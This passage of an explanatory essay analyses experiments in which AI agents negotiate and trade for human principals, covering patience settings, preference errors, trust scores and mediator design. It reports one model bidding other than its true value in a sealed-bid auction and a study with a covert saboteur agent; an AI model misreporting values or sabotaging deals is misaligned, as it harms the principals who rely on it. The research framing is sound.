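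Liang and Xu see patience as a setting that principals can use to their advantage. The discount factor in the prompt doesn't have to match how much delay hurts the principal, so a company in a hurry can deploy a patient agent. However, in their experiment the prompts told each agent the other's discount factor, and the agents had no reason to doubt it. In a real negotiation, a seller would have to infer the buyer's patience from its offers, since any buyer can claim to be patient. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much a developer could gain by changing the discount factor in its agent's prompt.

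The outcome also depends on how the agents communicate. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the share that GPT-5 Mini buyers got from GPT-5 Mini sellers rose from 41.9% to 51.3%, while results for Google's two stronger models shifted in favour of sellers. A platform that bans conversation to make negotiations easier to check may therefore also change who gains from them.

### What the agents don't know

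An agent can negotiate well and still buy the wrong thing. In Project Deal, one employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had guessed his taste correctly, but its short interview with him hadn't established that he didn't need another.

Project Swap measured this kind of error. Each participant talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and much less because of how the agents traded.

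No bargaining rule, however fair, can correct for utilities that were wrong from the start. Suppose two agents each favour a swap, and each has a 61% chance of being right that its principal would prefer the other book. If their errors are independent, the swap benefits both people only 37% of the time and leaves both worse off 15% of the time. The real figures are probably better, since an agent should find it easier to compare a thriller with a cookbook than with another thriller.

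Agents also have to learn about the other side, and they aren't good at using what they learn. Zhang and colleagues made some of the program's messages reveal its bargaining style and kept others neutral. All 13 models got a smaller share of the gain, by about 1 to 6 percentage points, when the messages were informative. Friendly messages led them to concede too much.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the missing information in stages. They first supplied the exact probabilities of the program's hidden characteristics, given everything the program had done so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best possible strategy, but supplying the actual characteristics closed the rest. GPT-4o-mini closed almost none of its gap even with the actual characteristics. Certain information would therefore help a strong model a great deal, but a weak model would make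 little use of it.

Similarly, Sarker and colleagues found that their agents could identify the covert saboteur within a few games, but this didn't reliably lead to more agreements. Keeping trust scores raised the agreement rate by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the prompt explained how to use the scores.

### What a mediator would need to know

When the two sides can pay each other, the quality of the agents seems to matter more than the choice between the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions. All three would have given Liang and Xu's buyers half of the gain, but their average share ranged from 40% to 70% depending on who made the model. The choice of rule matters far more in the chip problem without payments, where B's share ranges from 25 chips to all 100. The agents in these experiments weren't told to aim for a particular bargaining solution, so the results don't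 show how closely agents would follow one.

Liang and Xu's game allows a rough comparison between a mediator and negotiation. The mediator only needs to learn the buyer's demand to split the gain equally, since both sides know everything else. If average demand is 80, the best contract is for 80 units, and the expected gain is about 2,160, or 1,080 each. If the buyer claimed that average demand was 40, the mediator would set the quantity at 40 units and the buyer's profit would fall to about 720, so the buyer does better by being honest.

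If the buyer could report any number, it could increase its expected profit by lying. Its best lie would be to claim an average demand of about 73, which would raise its expected profit to about 1,129 and waste about 2% of the total gain. That loss is smaller than the weakest models' 9% but slightly larger than the strongest models' 1%. The mediator's main advantage would be a more predictable division, since even after this lie the buyer would get only 54% of the gain, whichever company's model it used.

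An agent may misreport its values even when it gains nothing by doing so. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two models in a sealed-bid auction where bidding one's true value is always the best strategy. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other bid its exact value only once, though it usually came close. In every trial, the item still went to the agent that valued it most. A mediator that needs accurate values should therefore get them directly from the principal or its records.

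In the book market, even an honest agent couldn't have reported its principal's preferences accurately. A mediator that relied on the same five-minute conversations would start with the same mistaken rankings. It could do better by asking people to compare the particular books on offer, especially where the answer would change the result. To equalise gains as well, it would need a way to measure one person's gain against another's, which rankings don't provide.

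A mediator with less information can still let the agents negotiate, then reject any deal that leaves either side worse off than no deal and suggest changes that both principals prefer. This would catch many of the bad contracts that weak models sign, and it might have prevented one employee from ending up with a second snowboard. But it would not alter an agreement that gives one side 70% of the gain, because a different price would make one principal worse off.
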